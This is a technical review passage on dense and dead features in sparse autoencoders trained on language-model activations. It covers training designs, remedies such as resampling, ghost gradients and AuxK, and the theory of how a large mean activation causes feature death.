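# Dense and dead features in sparse autoencoders of language models, and whether binary codes avoid them

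## Sparse autoencoders and what counts as a dense or dead feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions, in the hope that a person can say what each feature stands for. Two common problems are dense features, which are active on a large share of all text, and dead features, which are never active. Researchers disagree about whether dense features are a fault of the training or accurately reflect the model, and about whether a code made only of zeros and ones would avoid both problems.

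### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each update a list of numbers for every token. Those numbers are the model's activations, and the list that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token. These lists are the only input to later layers, so they must contain any information the model has computed about a token, such as its language or its place in the sentence.

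Interpreting a model one neuron (one unit of a layer) at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

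The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for why individual neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. It holds that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Interference between these directions stays small as long as only a few of the concepts are present on any one token.

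An SAE is meant to recover the directions that represent concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract more than 4,000 features from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, according to Anthropic's summary page. The method rests on the assumption that few concepts are present at once, so a feature that fires on a third of all tokens seems to conflict with it.

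### The network and its training

Let $x$ be the activation vector of one token, with $n$ entries. The SAE has $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives every feature a raw score. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the features that remain, each in proportion to its activation, to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error and, in some designs, a penalty $S$ on the use of features:

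$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The network needs some sparsity constraint because, with more features than dimensions, it could otherwise reproduce $x$ perfectly using meaningless features. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one token. There are three common ways to keep L0 low.

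**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and took $S$ to be the sum of all feature activations (the L1 norm). This penalty is easy to train with, but it penalizes the strength of features as well as their number. The loss falls if an active feature takes a slightly smaller value than an accurate reconstruction needs, so the SAE systematically underestimates activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this bias shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. To correct it, they propose the Gated SAE, in which one part of the encoder determines which features are active and another estimates how strongly.

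In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at $k$.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature in a JumpReLU SAE its own threshold $\theta$. Scores above the threshold pass unchanged, and scores below it become zero. The penalty counts active features directly. This count is a step function of the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train the threshold. Training instead uses a surrogate gradient that is non-zero when a score falls within a narrow window around the threshold. Averaged over many tokens, it estimates how the expected loss would change if the threshold moved slightly, which is generally not zero. BatchTopK, a related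 design, uses a single threshold for the whole SAE (*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*).

### Firing rates and where studies draw the line

The firing rate of feature $i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. Over a sample of $N$ tokens,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = L_0.$$

Both sides of the second equation count the same firings, so the mean firing rate is $L_0/M$ however unevenly the firings are distributed across features. Papers also call the firing rate activation density or frequency.

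Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature (also called a "latent") dense when it fires on more than 10% of tokens. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses the same cutoff. The choice of 10% has no mathematical basis, and Sun and colleagues also plot their counts at 5%, 20% and 30%. A feature is conventionally called dead when it doesn't fire over some stated number of tokens, and that number is also a choice. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which applies an SAE to a medical model, describes it only as a predefined threshold.

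| Study | Dense | Dead | Sample for firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | above 10%; also 5%, 20%, 30% | no count | 100 million tokens for their own SAEs |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (JumpReLU) | above 10%; also 1% | fewer than 1 firing in 10 million tokens | 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | no fixed cutoff | silent for 10 million tokens | 15 million tokens |
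| *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* | no fixed cutoff | silent for a chosen number of tokens | 500,000 samples |

The choice of cutoff can change which design looks better. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. At a cutoff of 1%, Gated SAEs have about as many such features as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs that reconstruct best.

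Dictionary size also matters. In the same study, fewer than 0.06% of features fire on more than 10% of tokens, but the dictionaries hold about 131,000 features, so each SAE could have nearly 80 dense features. Sun and colleagues assign 21 dense features near the end of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to one type and put that type at 20% of the total. That implies about 105 dense features in a dictionary of 16,384, or 0.64%. This share is at least ten times that of the other study, but the number of dense features may be only a third larger. In a small dictionary with a large $k$, "dense" no longer singles out unusual features. One of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained has 2,048 features and $k = 512$, so its average feature fires on 25% of tokens.

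Sample size is the main source of error in identifying dead features. If a feature fires with probability $p$ on each token, independently, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. A feature that fires once in a million tokens has a 61% chance of looking dead in a sample of 500,000, but less than a one in 20,000 chance in a sample of 10 million. Real firings cluster, because a rare subject can fill one document and be absent from the next thousand, so the risk of wrongly labelling a feature dead is higher than the formula gives. The JumpReLU study's sample of about 10.2 million tokens is only slightly larger than the number of tokens in its criterion for a dead feature, so a single firing can decide the label. Dense features are much easier to measure, since 10,000 independent tokens would estimate a firing rate of 10% to within a percentage point.

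### Where the 32 places go

Take a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 32$. The mean firing rate is 32/16,384, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose that twenty features each fire on 40% of tokens. On average they take $20 \times 0.4 = 8$ of the 32 places on each token, so 0.12% of the dictionary accounts for a quarter of all firings. If half of the remaining 16,364 features are dead, about 8,200 features share the other 24 places, with a mean firing rate of 0.29%. The L0 is still 32, the same as in an SAE with no dense or dead features, so checking only the L0 would miss both.

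Twenty features that each fire on 40% of tokens fill an average of eight places per token. This is more than Gao and colleagues describe for GPT-2 small, where the densest features fire on about 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens and together fill an average of 1.25 places. It is in the range of the Gemma SAE, whose 105 features above 10% must together fill more than ten.

Such an uneven division is possible because the sparsity rules act on one token at a time. TopK limits how many features are active on this token, then on the next, and sets no limit on how often the same feature may be among them. An SAE in which 64 features each fired on half of all tokens while the other 16,320 never fired would obey $k = 32$ equally well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, make the same point about the L0 penalty of JumpReLU. Averaged over a batch it equals

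$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i = \lambda M \bar{p},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the firing rate in the batch and $\bar{p}$ the mean rate. Only the mean enters. One feature that fires on 40% of tokens costs as much as 200 features that fire on 0.2% each, so if the dense one does more for the reconstruction, training has no reason to prefer the others. The L1 penalty adds up strengths rather than counts, but it too is a sum over single tokens and has no term for how often a particular feature fires.

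### What dead and dense features cost

A dead feature takes up memory and computation but describes nothing. It tends to stay dead because a feature with zero activation contributes nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient from it. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. In their own tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died and reconstruction was substantially worse. Remedies include resampling, which resets dead features, and AuxK, which gives them a training loss of their own. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features and ended with 7% dead.

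Dense features are hard to explain. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it fires, but if it fires on a third of all tokens, those texts look much like text in general. One of the recurring dense features that Gao and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small responds most strongly to repetitive sequences, such as series of dates or chapter numbers, yet randomly chosen examples of it firing seem to have nothing in common. Sun and colleagues also find dense features hard to interpret from their activation patterns alone, though the features may still do something useful in the model.

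An SAE has too many features to read by hand, so researchers mostly rely on automatic interpretability scores. A language model receives passages on which a feature fires, with the activations marked, and writes a short explanation. A language model then uses that explanation to predict where or how strongly the feature fires in further, unmarked passages. The score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. Smith and colleagues show the explaining model the strongest examples, weaker ones and some passages where the feature doesn't fire, and score by rank correlation. In simpler versions, a model predicts only whether a passage activates the feature, and researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision (how many predicted firings are real) with recall (how many real firings are predicted).

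Scores depend partly on the procedure used. The JumpReLU study had Gemini Flash, a Google model, predict activations on the same passages from which it had written the explanation, which is an easier test than using held-out text. An SAE with random, untrained weights scored markedly worse in that study but still clearly above zero, so a low positive score is weak evidence that a feature is interpretable. Gao and colleagues also point to a bias towards broad explanations. For example, a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" can get a high score with an explanation that covers every "stop".

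A feature's density directly affects the score its explanation gets. Suppose the explanation is "fires everywhere". On ordinary text, its recall is perfect and its precision equals the feature's firing rate. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens therefore gets an F1 of 0.57 for an explanation with no content, while one that fires on 0.2% gets 0.004. Scorers can reduce this effect by testing on equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, but scores from tests with different proportions are then hard to compare. This may partly explain why the studies do not quite agree. Smith and colleagues found that interpretability falls as firing rate rises, at every sparsity level they tried, whereas *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* reports no correlation between density and F1. The latter result comes from one SAE on a specialised model,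 so it is weak evidence against the general pattern.

A further problem is that researchers usually score a random sample of features and take the plain mean, which gives dense features little weight. In the budget example, the twenty dense features are 0.24% of the live ones, so even if all twenty scored zero, the plain mean would hardly change. But a quarter of the features active on a typical token would then make no sense to a person looking at them. Smith and colleagues propose weighting each feature's score by its firing rate, so that the average reflects the features active on a typical token.

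## Training experiments that try to revive dead features

Dead features tend to stay dead because they receive no gradient, as the training equations show. Let $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ be the raw score of feature $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $r = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. For a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the gradients on one token are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\,(\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot r)\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i(x)\, r.$$

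When a feature's score is negative, both gradients are zero. If the score is negative on every token in the data, no token changes the feature's weights, and the feature can recover only if something else changes, such as a bias that all features share.

The first gradient also shows how features die. Training raises a feature's score on a token only if $2\,d_i \cdot r > \lambda$, so its direction must explain enough of the remaining error to outweigh the penalty. Early in training most directions are close to random, so a feature that fires will often fail this test, and each failure lowers its score. TopK has no L1 penalty, but it passes a gradient only to the $k$ features it selects. With $k = 32$, a feature that always ranks 33rd gets no gradient, however high its score. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the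 problem feature starvation and argue that hard selection rules such as TopK make it worse.

### Resampling, and features that are almost dead

*Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, resampled dead features. At intervals during training, the procedure finds features that have not fired for many steps and resets each one's encoder weights to point along a data point that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. The feature then fires on that data point, receives gradients again, and can learn to reduce the large error there. Anthropic found that resampling gave better results because more of the dictionary was in use.

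Resampling restarts a feature but leaves the L1 penalty in place, so the feature can die again. It can also end up firing very rarely, which the usual definition of "dead" does not cover. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated Anthropic's study in 2023 with a simpler form of resampling that re-initialised the weights. None of his features was strictly dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, in a cluster clearly separate from the rest. This cluster was not interpretable, and removing all of it lowered his measure of reconstruction only from 92% to 91%, so a dictionary with no dead features can still be mostly wasted. By his figures, Anthropic's main SAE, with 4,096 features, had 4% dead and 7% in the ultra-low-frequency cluster.

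The encoder vectors in this cluster were nearly identical, almost all with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their average, and a second SAE with a different random seed learned the same direction. The decoder vectors of these features looked random. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, offers an explanation. The features never learned a useful decoder direction, so training pushed their weights down whenever they fired. The SAE also subtracted a fixed bias from every input, which left a constant non-zero value on neurons that were only weakly active across the dataset. Weights on those neurons act as an extra negative bias, and all the failing features learned the same weights.

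On this account, ultra-low features and dead features have the same cause. A feature gets no gradient on tokens where it is off, so the pressure on it to stop firing weakens as it fires less, and its firing rate might approach zero without reaching it. Nanda's own run fits this only partly, because the firing rates of his cluster began to drift upwards after about 1.6 billion tokens.

### Ghost gradients

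The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced resampling with ghost gradients, an extra loss that gives dead features a gradient while they are still off. It has four steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction error $r$ as usual, and mark as dead every feature that has not fired for 2 million tokens.
2. Run the SAE a second time with only the dead features, using an exponential in place of ReLU. Their combined output is $g = \sum_{i \in \text{dead}} e^{z_i} d_i$.
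3. Rescale $g$ to half the length of $r$, and take the squared distance between the two.
4. Rescale that distance to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

Training treats the scale factors as constants when computing gradients. The exponential is positive and rising everywhere, so even a feature with a very negative score gets a gradient. The output of the dead features is only half as long as the error it should match, so gradient updates tend to raise their scores until they fire.

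Anthropic reported SAEs with very few dead features, often none, that performed as well as or better than resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Anthropic considered this worthwhile because very large SAEs could easily lose more than half of their features even with resampling.

Later evidence weakened this result. A month later Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so the extra loss had applied to all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that some of the benefit came from helping all features early on rather than from reviving dead ones. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models, but they made little difference in the first tests on larger models and did worse than resampling in at least one outside replication. By the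 March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, other changes to training had made several earlier interventions redundant, so Anthropic revised its view of ghost gradients.

### AuxK and a better starting point

AuxK, the remedy that Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI, also asks dead features to predict the reconstruction error. It fits the TopK design more simply. Among the dead features, it selects the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the highest scores and adds a second loss:

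$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \Big\lVert r - \sum_{i \in T} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $T$ is the selected set and $\alpha$ a weight. Dead features compete for these places only with each other, so they can get a gradient without first displacing a live feature.

Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with initializing the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature starts out detecting the same direction it writes. When such a feature fires, the input already has a component along $d_i$, so adding $d_i$ is likely to reduce the error. If the encoder and decoder directions were unrelated, adding $d_i$ would reduce the error only by chance. Their 16-million-feature SAE used both measures and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It ended with 7% of its features dead, which is still more than a million.

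Anthropic arrived at the same initialisation independently. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a training method that left under 1% of features dead without resampling or ghost gradients. A feature counted as dead if it had not fired in 10 million samples. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises over the first 5% of training, which gives features time to find a direction before the penalty reaches full strength. The penalty also multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so the SAE can't lower the penalty by using small activations and long decoder vectors. Anthropic considered this the most important change from its 2023 method, but it had not tested every change separately. The example runs used SAEs with 131,072 features on models of one and four layers.

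Counts were much higher on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. Anthropic trained three SAEs on it in 2024. Roughly 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE still had more than four times as many live features as the 4-million one, so the share of dead features measures how much of the dictionary was wasted but is a poor guide to how much the SAE found.

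Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) brings back a loss aimed at silent features. This "pre-act loss" penalizes any feature that doesn't fire, which pushes its score up. Its weight is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ because nearly every feature is silent on any given token. Anthropic also sets the encoder biases from a sample of the data so that about 10,000 features fire on each token at the start of training. It calls the pre-act loss extremely helpful against dead features but doesn't report counts of them.

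The 2025 recipe also uses a tanh sparsity penalty, which rises with activation strength and then levels off. Anthropic had set this kind of penalty aside in February 2024 because it produced many more high-frequency features than L1 did, some with frequencies above 10%, and the features were much harder to interpret. A recipe that leaves few dead features may therefore still produce many dense ones, and counting only dead features would not detect this.

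### Changing the penalty

Chaudhry and colleagues try to prevent starvation without any special treatment of dead features. Their argument concerns correlated directions. If two decoder directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can switch the best L1-penalised code from one feature to the other. An SAE's encoder is a single linear layer followed by ReLU, which cannot easily follow such jumps, so some features never get established. Their adaptive elastic net SAE uses the loss

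$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i\, |f_i(x)| + \lambda_2 \lVert f(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The squared term makes it cheaper to share activity among similar features. Two parallel features at 0.5 each incur half the squared penalty of one feature at 1. The weights $w_i$ depend on a running average of each feature's activation $\bar{f}_i$, compared with the average $\bar{f}_{\text{ref}}$ of the most active features:

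$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{f}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{f}_i + \epsilon}\right)^{\gamma},$$

within fixed limits. An established feature therefore pays a small L1 penalty, which reduces shrinkage, and a rarely active one pays a large penalty. With the settings for the larger language model, a feature at a hundredth of the reference level pays ten times the ordinary rate. To keep this from killing features at the start, training begins with equal weights and phases in the adaptive ones.

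Chaudhry and colleagues compared the design with TopK on synthetic data and on two language models. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time and an expected similarity of 0.9 between any two directions. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Data | L0 (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
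|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, highly correlated | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Synthetic, highly correlated | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 features | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 features | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 features | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 features | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
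| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 features | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 features | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The synthetic result connects dead features to dense ones. If the TopK SAE had 1,024 features, like the dictionary behind the data, a 97.7% death rate would leave about 24 alive. Since 16 are active on every token, those 24 would fire on about two thirds of tokens on average, so almost every feature would be either dead or very dense. The test is extreme, though, and all the designs worked reasonably well when the directions were uncorrelated. If the coefficients are positive, directions this similar also give the data a large average vector, which can kill features for a separate reason.

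On the language models, the elastic net had fewer dead features in five of six comparisons but explained less variance in all six. It is also unclear which part of the design reduces the number of dead features. Chaudhry and colleagues credit the adaptive weights because they say these penalise highly active features more, but their formula penalises those features less.

A bigger problem is that Chaudhry and colleagues trained every model without resampling or auxiliary losses, so the table compares their design with a bare TopK SAE, which few people would now train at this scale. They suggest that some features stay inactive on Llama because training was too short to reach very specialised ones. But they trained on 400 million tokens, or about 3,000 per feature, and the 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues had about 2,500 per feature. This is only a rough comparison because the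 models and data differ, but it suggests that leaving out resampling and auxiliary losses accounts for a large part of the 80%.

### Controlling the firing rate directly

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Group Bias Adaptation, a method that limits how often each feature fires. It divides the features into groups, each with a target firing rate. By default, it uses ten groups with targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% down to 0.1%, so that some features can track common concepts and others rare ones.

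Gradient descent trains the weights but not the encoder biases. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the biases:

- If a feature fires more often than its target, the rule lowers its bias by a fraction of the highest score it has recently reached.
- If it fires on less than one token in a million, the rule raises its bias by a fraction of the average highest score in its group. It uses the group because a dead feature has no positive scores of its own.

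A feature between these limits keeps its bias, so the targets act as ceilings. Many of the features in Nanda's ultra-low cluster would fall in this gap, since a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is well above the threshold for help. The rule never lets a bias fall below −1, to avoid silencing features for very common concepts. Chen and colleagues found several dense features that fired more often than the highest target, even though the rule pushes directly against such features.

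They tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, using SAEs with about 66,000 features trained on 100 million tokens. Reconstruction was about as good as with TopK at the same sparsity, and better than with an L1 penalty. They also proved that a simplified version of the method recovers every true feature when the data follow their statistical model. Real activations may not follow that model, so the proof is more a reason to try the method than evidence about language models.

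Chen and colleagues also checked whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same features. Their method was more consistent than TopK, but L1 was more consistent than both in three of four comparisons. To keep rarely active features from affecting the result, they checked only the top 0.3% and 0.05% of features (about 200 and 33 of 66,000), ranked by how strongly or distinctively they activate. These probably don't include any features that the bias rule revived.

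### Whether the revived features are useful

A lower dead count shows that a remedy makes more features fire, but not whether those features represent anything. The evidence on that is mostly indirect.

The remedies improve reconstruction, and Gao and colleagues found that with AuxK and the matched initialisation, larger dictionaries also generally did better on other tests. One test used 61 labelled datasets to measure whether single features track known properties of text, such as sentiment or language. Another measured whether removing a feature changes the model's predictions for only a few tokens. These results suggest that the extra capacity helps somewhat, but they concern whole dictionaries and don't separate features that AuxK rescued from features that would have stayed active without it.

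Better reconstruction doesn't by itself show that revived features reveal more about the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but would reveal nothing about the model. Resampling and ghost gradients both direct revived features at the errors the SAE still makes, so they could move it some way toward this extreme.

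Other results suggest that extra live features can contribute very little. Nanda's 60% were alive by the strict definition and added about one percentage point. In the Llama experiment at an L0 of 128, the elastic net had about 80,000 live features and TopK about 26,000, yet TopK explained much more of the variance. Chaudhry and colleagues leave the interpretability of their features to future work. A better test would delete only the revived features, measure the damage, and compare their explanation scores with those of features that never died.

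Binary codes should be compared with an SAE that already uses remedies for dead features, such as AuxK and a matched initialisation. A bare TopK SAE can lose most of its dictionary, so a binary code that has fewer dead features than one may have done no more than those remedies already do. The comparison should use the same dictionary size, L0, number of training tokens and definition of a dead feature. It should also include reconstruction and the number of almost-dead features, since a design can reach a low dead count by reconstructing poorly or by leaving many features almost dead.

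## Theory and measurement: how the average activation makes features dead or always on

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that a large average activation can leave many features dead before the first training step. The same average makes other features fire on every token. Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all treat dead features as a training problem.

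### A constant part and a varying part

Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector over many tokens. Before training the biases are zero, so the raw score of feature $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the text. Suppose that one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The large dimension adds 10 to a feature with a weight of +0.01 on it and subtracts 10 from a feature with a weight of −0.01. The other dimensions together contribute a signal with a standard deviation of only about 1, so the first feature fires on every token and the second never fires. Only features with a weight very close to zero on the large dimension respond to the text.

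Simon and colleagues call such dimensions outliers. They measure the overall severity as

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. This mean offset is large when the average activation is long compared with the variation around it.

### From the mean offset to a death rate

The share of features that start out dead follows from $\gamma$ in four steps.

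1. Each encoder vector starts as a random vector of length 1 in $n$ dimensions. Its product with any fixed vector $v$ is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert/\sqrt{n}$. The shifts of the features therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{n}$.
2. The difference $x - \mu$ has a typical length of $\lVert \sigma \rVert$, so by the same argument the signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{n}$.
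3. A feature with a negative shift survives if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one of the $N$ tokens in the sample. The expected number of such tokens drops to one when the shift is $C$ signal standard deviations below zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C \approx 4.26$.
4. A feature therefore counts as dead if its shift is below $-C\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of features below that line:

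$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies to both narrow and wide models. A mean of 1,000 in one dimension has the same effect as a mean of 316 in each of ten dimensions, because $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is the same. Sample size matters little, since $C$ rises only from 3.72 for 10,000 tokens to 4.75 for a million.

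In a TopK SAE a positive score is not enough, because the feature must also rank among the top $k$ of $M$ features on some token. When $\gamma$ is large, the $k$ features with the largest shifts win on almost every token. The score needed to get in is then nearly constant, at $t_k \lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{n}$ with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/M)$. Putting this value in place of zero in steps 3 and 4 gives

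$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This rate includes every feature that never reaches the top $k$, even those whose scores are always negative. The table gives the rate for 8,192 features and $k = 64$, where $t_k \approx 2.42$. The last two columns are calculated by dividing the 64 places among the features still alive.

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK | Live features, TopK | Mean firing rate of live features |
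|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% | about 720 | 9% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 | 47% |
| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% | 64 | 100% |

If all 8,192 features were alive, their mean firing rate would be 0.8%. At $\gamma = 15$, the average live feature's firing rate is far above the usual 10% cutoff for a dense feature, so the mean offset produces both dead and dense features.

A ReLU SAE doesn't limit how many features can fire at once, but it too should start with both dead and always-on features. Positive shifts are as common as negative ones, so the share of features that fire on every token should equal the share that never fire. At $\gamma = 15$, each share would be 39%, leaving 22% of features that fire on some tokens but not others.

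### How well the formulas fit

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic data. Each data point had 50 dimensions and combined five of 100 known directions, and a constant added to one dimension set $\gamma$ to values from about 1 to 50. The number of dead features rose with every increase in $\gamma$, and the ReLU formula matched the counts closely. The TopK formula is tight only above $\gamma \approx 3$. At lower values the signal can change which features have the highest scores, so the score a feature needs to be selected varies. In a second test they kept the average fixed and changed the spread. The death rates followed the same curves, which supports their claim that the ratio of average to spread matters, not either quantity alone.

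They then computed $\gamma$ and the initial death rate for 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, so layers with a higher $\gamma$ usually had more dead features. But the ReLU formula overstates the death rate by 5 to 15% on layers whose activations have heavy tails (more frequent extreme values), because the derivation assumes that the signal follows a normal distribution. On one protein-model layer, the largest signal in 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, rather than the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, which was enough to activate features that the formula counts as dead.

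The measured $\gamma$ also depends on whether the activations are rescaled. Simon and colleagues first rescale every token's activation vector to the same length, because length doesn't affect how the features rank on that token. Without rescaling, differences in length between tokens would inflate $\sigma$ and make the offset look smaller than it is. In one vision model, the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death was −0.61 without this step. For GPT-2, the rescaled $\gamma$ is typically 2.5 times the raw one, so a raw value can understate the risk in a language model.

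### Language models are mostly mild cases

Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of ModernBERT. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on a middle layer of each of three of these models (GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large). The severe cases were mostly protein, genomic and vision models. With the same configuration, almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

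Autoencoders for language models also start with some dead features. In a comparison of single layers before training, 4% of features never reached the top 64 for Pythia-70M, 10% for Pythia-410M, 33% for GPT-2, 51% for ModernBERT-Large and 68% for ModernBERT. Training can evidently revive such features when the offset is moderate.

The largest of these language models has about 400 million parameters, and the dictionaries have 8,192 features. In much larger settings, such as the TopK runs of Chaudhry and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the SAE's features have died. We don't know how much the mean offset contributed there, but the result for small language models suggests that other causes may be involved too.

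### How features come back during training

A dead feature gets no gradient, so it can revive only if something else in the SAE changes. For example, the input bias could change. Many SAEs subtract this vector from every activation before encoding and add it back after decoding. If it became equal to $\mu$, all the shifts would vanish.

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$ in three ways: normally, with the input bias frozen, and with AuxK. In all three, features that had positive scores but had never reached the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps. The features most aligned with $\mu$ fire on everything at first and quickly learn to reconstruct the average. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the score needed to reach the top $k$, so other features can enter.

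Features with permanently negative scores revived only as the input bias moved towards $\mu$, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. When the bias was frozen, they never revived. Such features can't revive this way in an SAE without an input bias, such as one of the binary designs.

The bias learns the average slowly. The gradient of an encoder weight contains the input as a factor, so it grows with the size of the average, while the gradient of the bias does not. The live features therefore learn the average first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze everything else, the bias reached 99% of $\mu$ in about 120,000 steps. In normal training it reached only about 87% after a million steps.

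| $\gamma$ (synthetic data) | Share of $\mu$ that the input bias learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% within 200,000 steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50% to 70% after 2 million steps |

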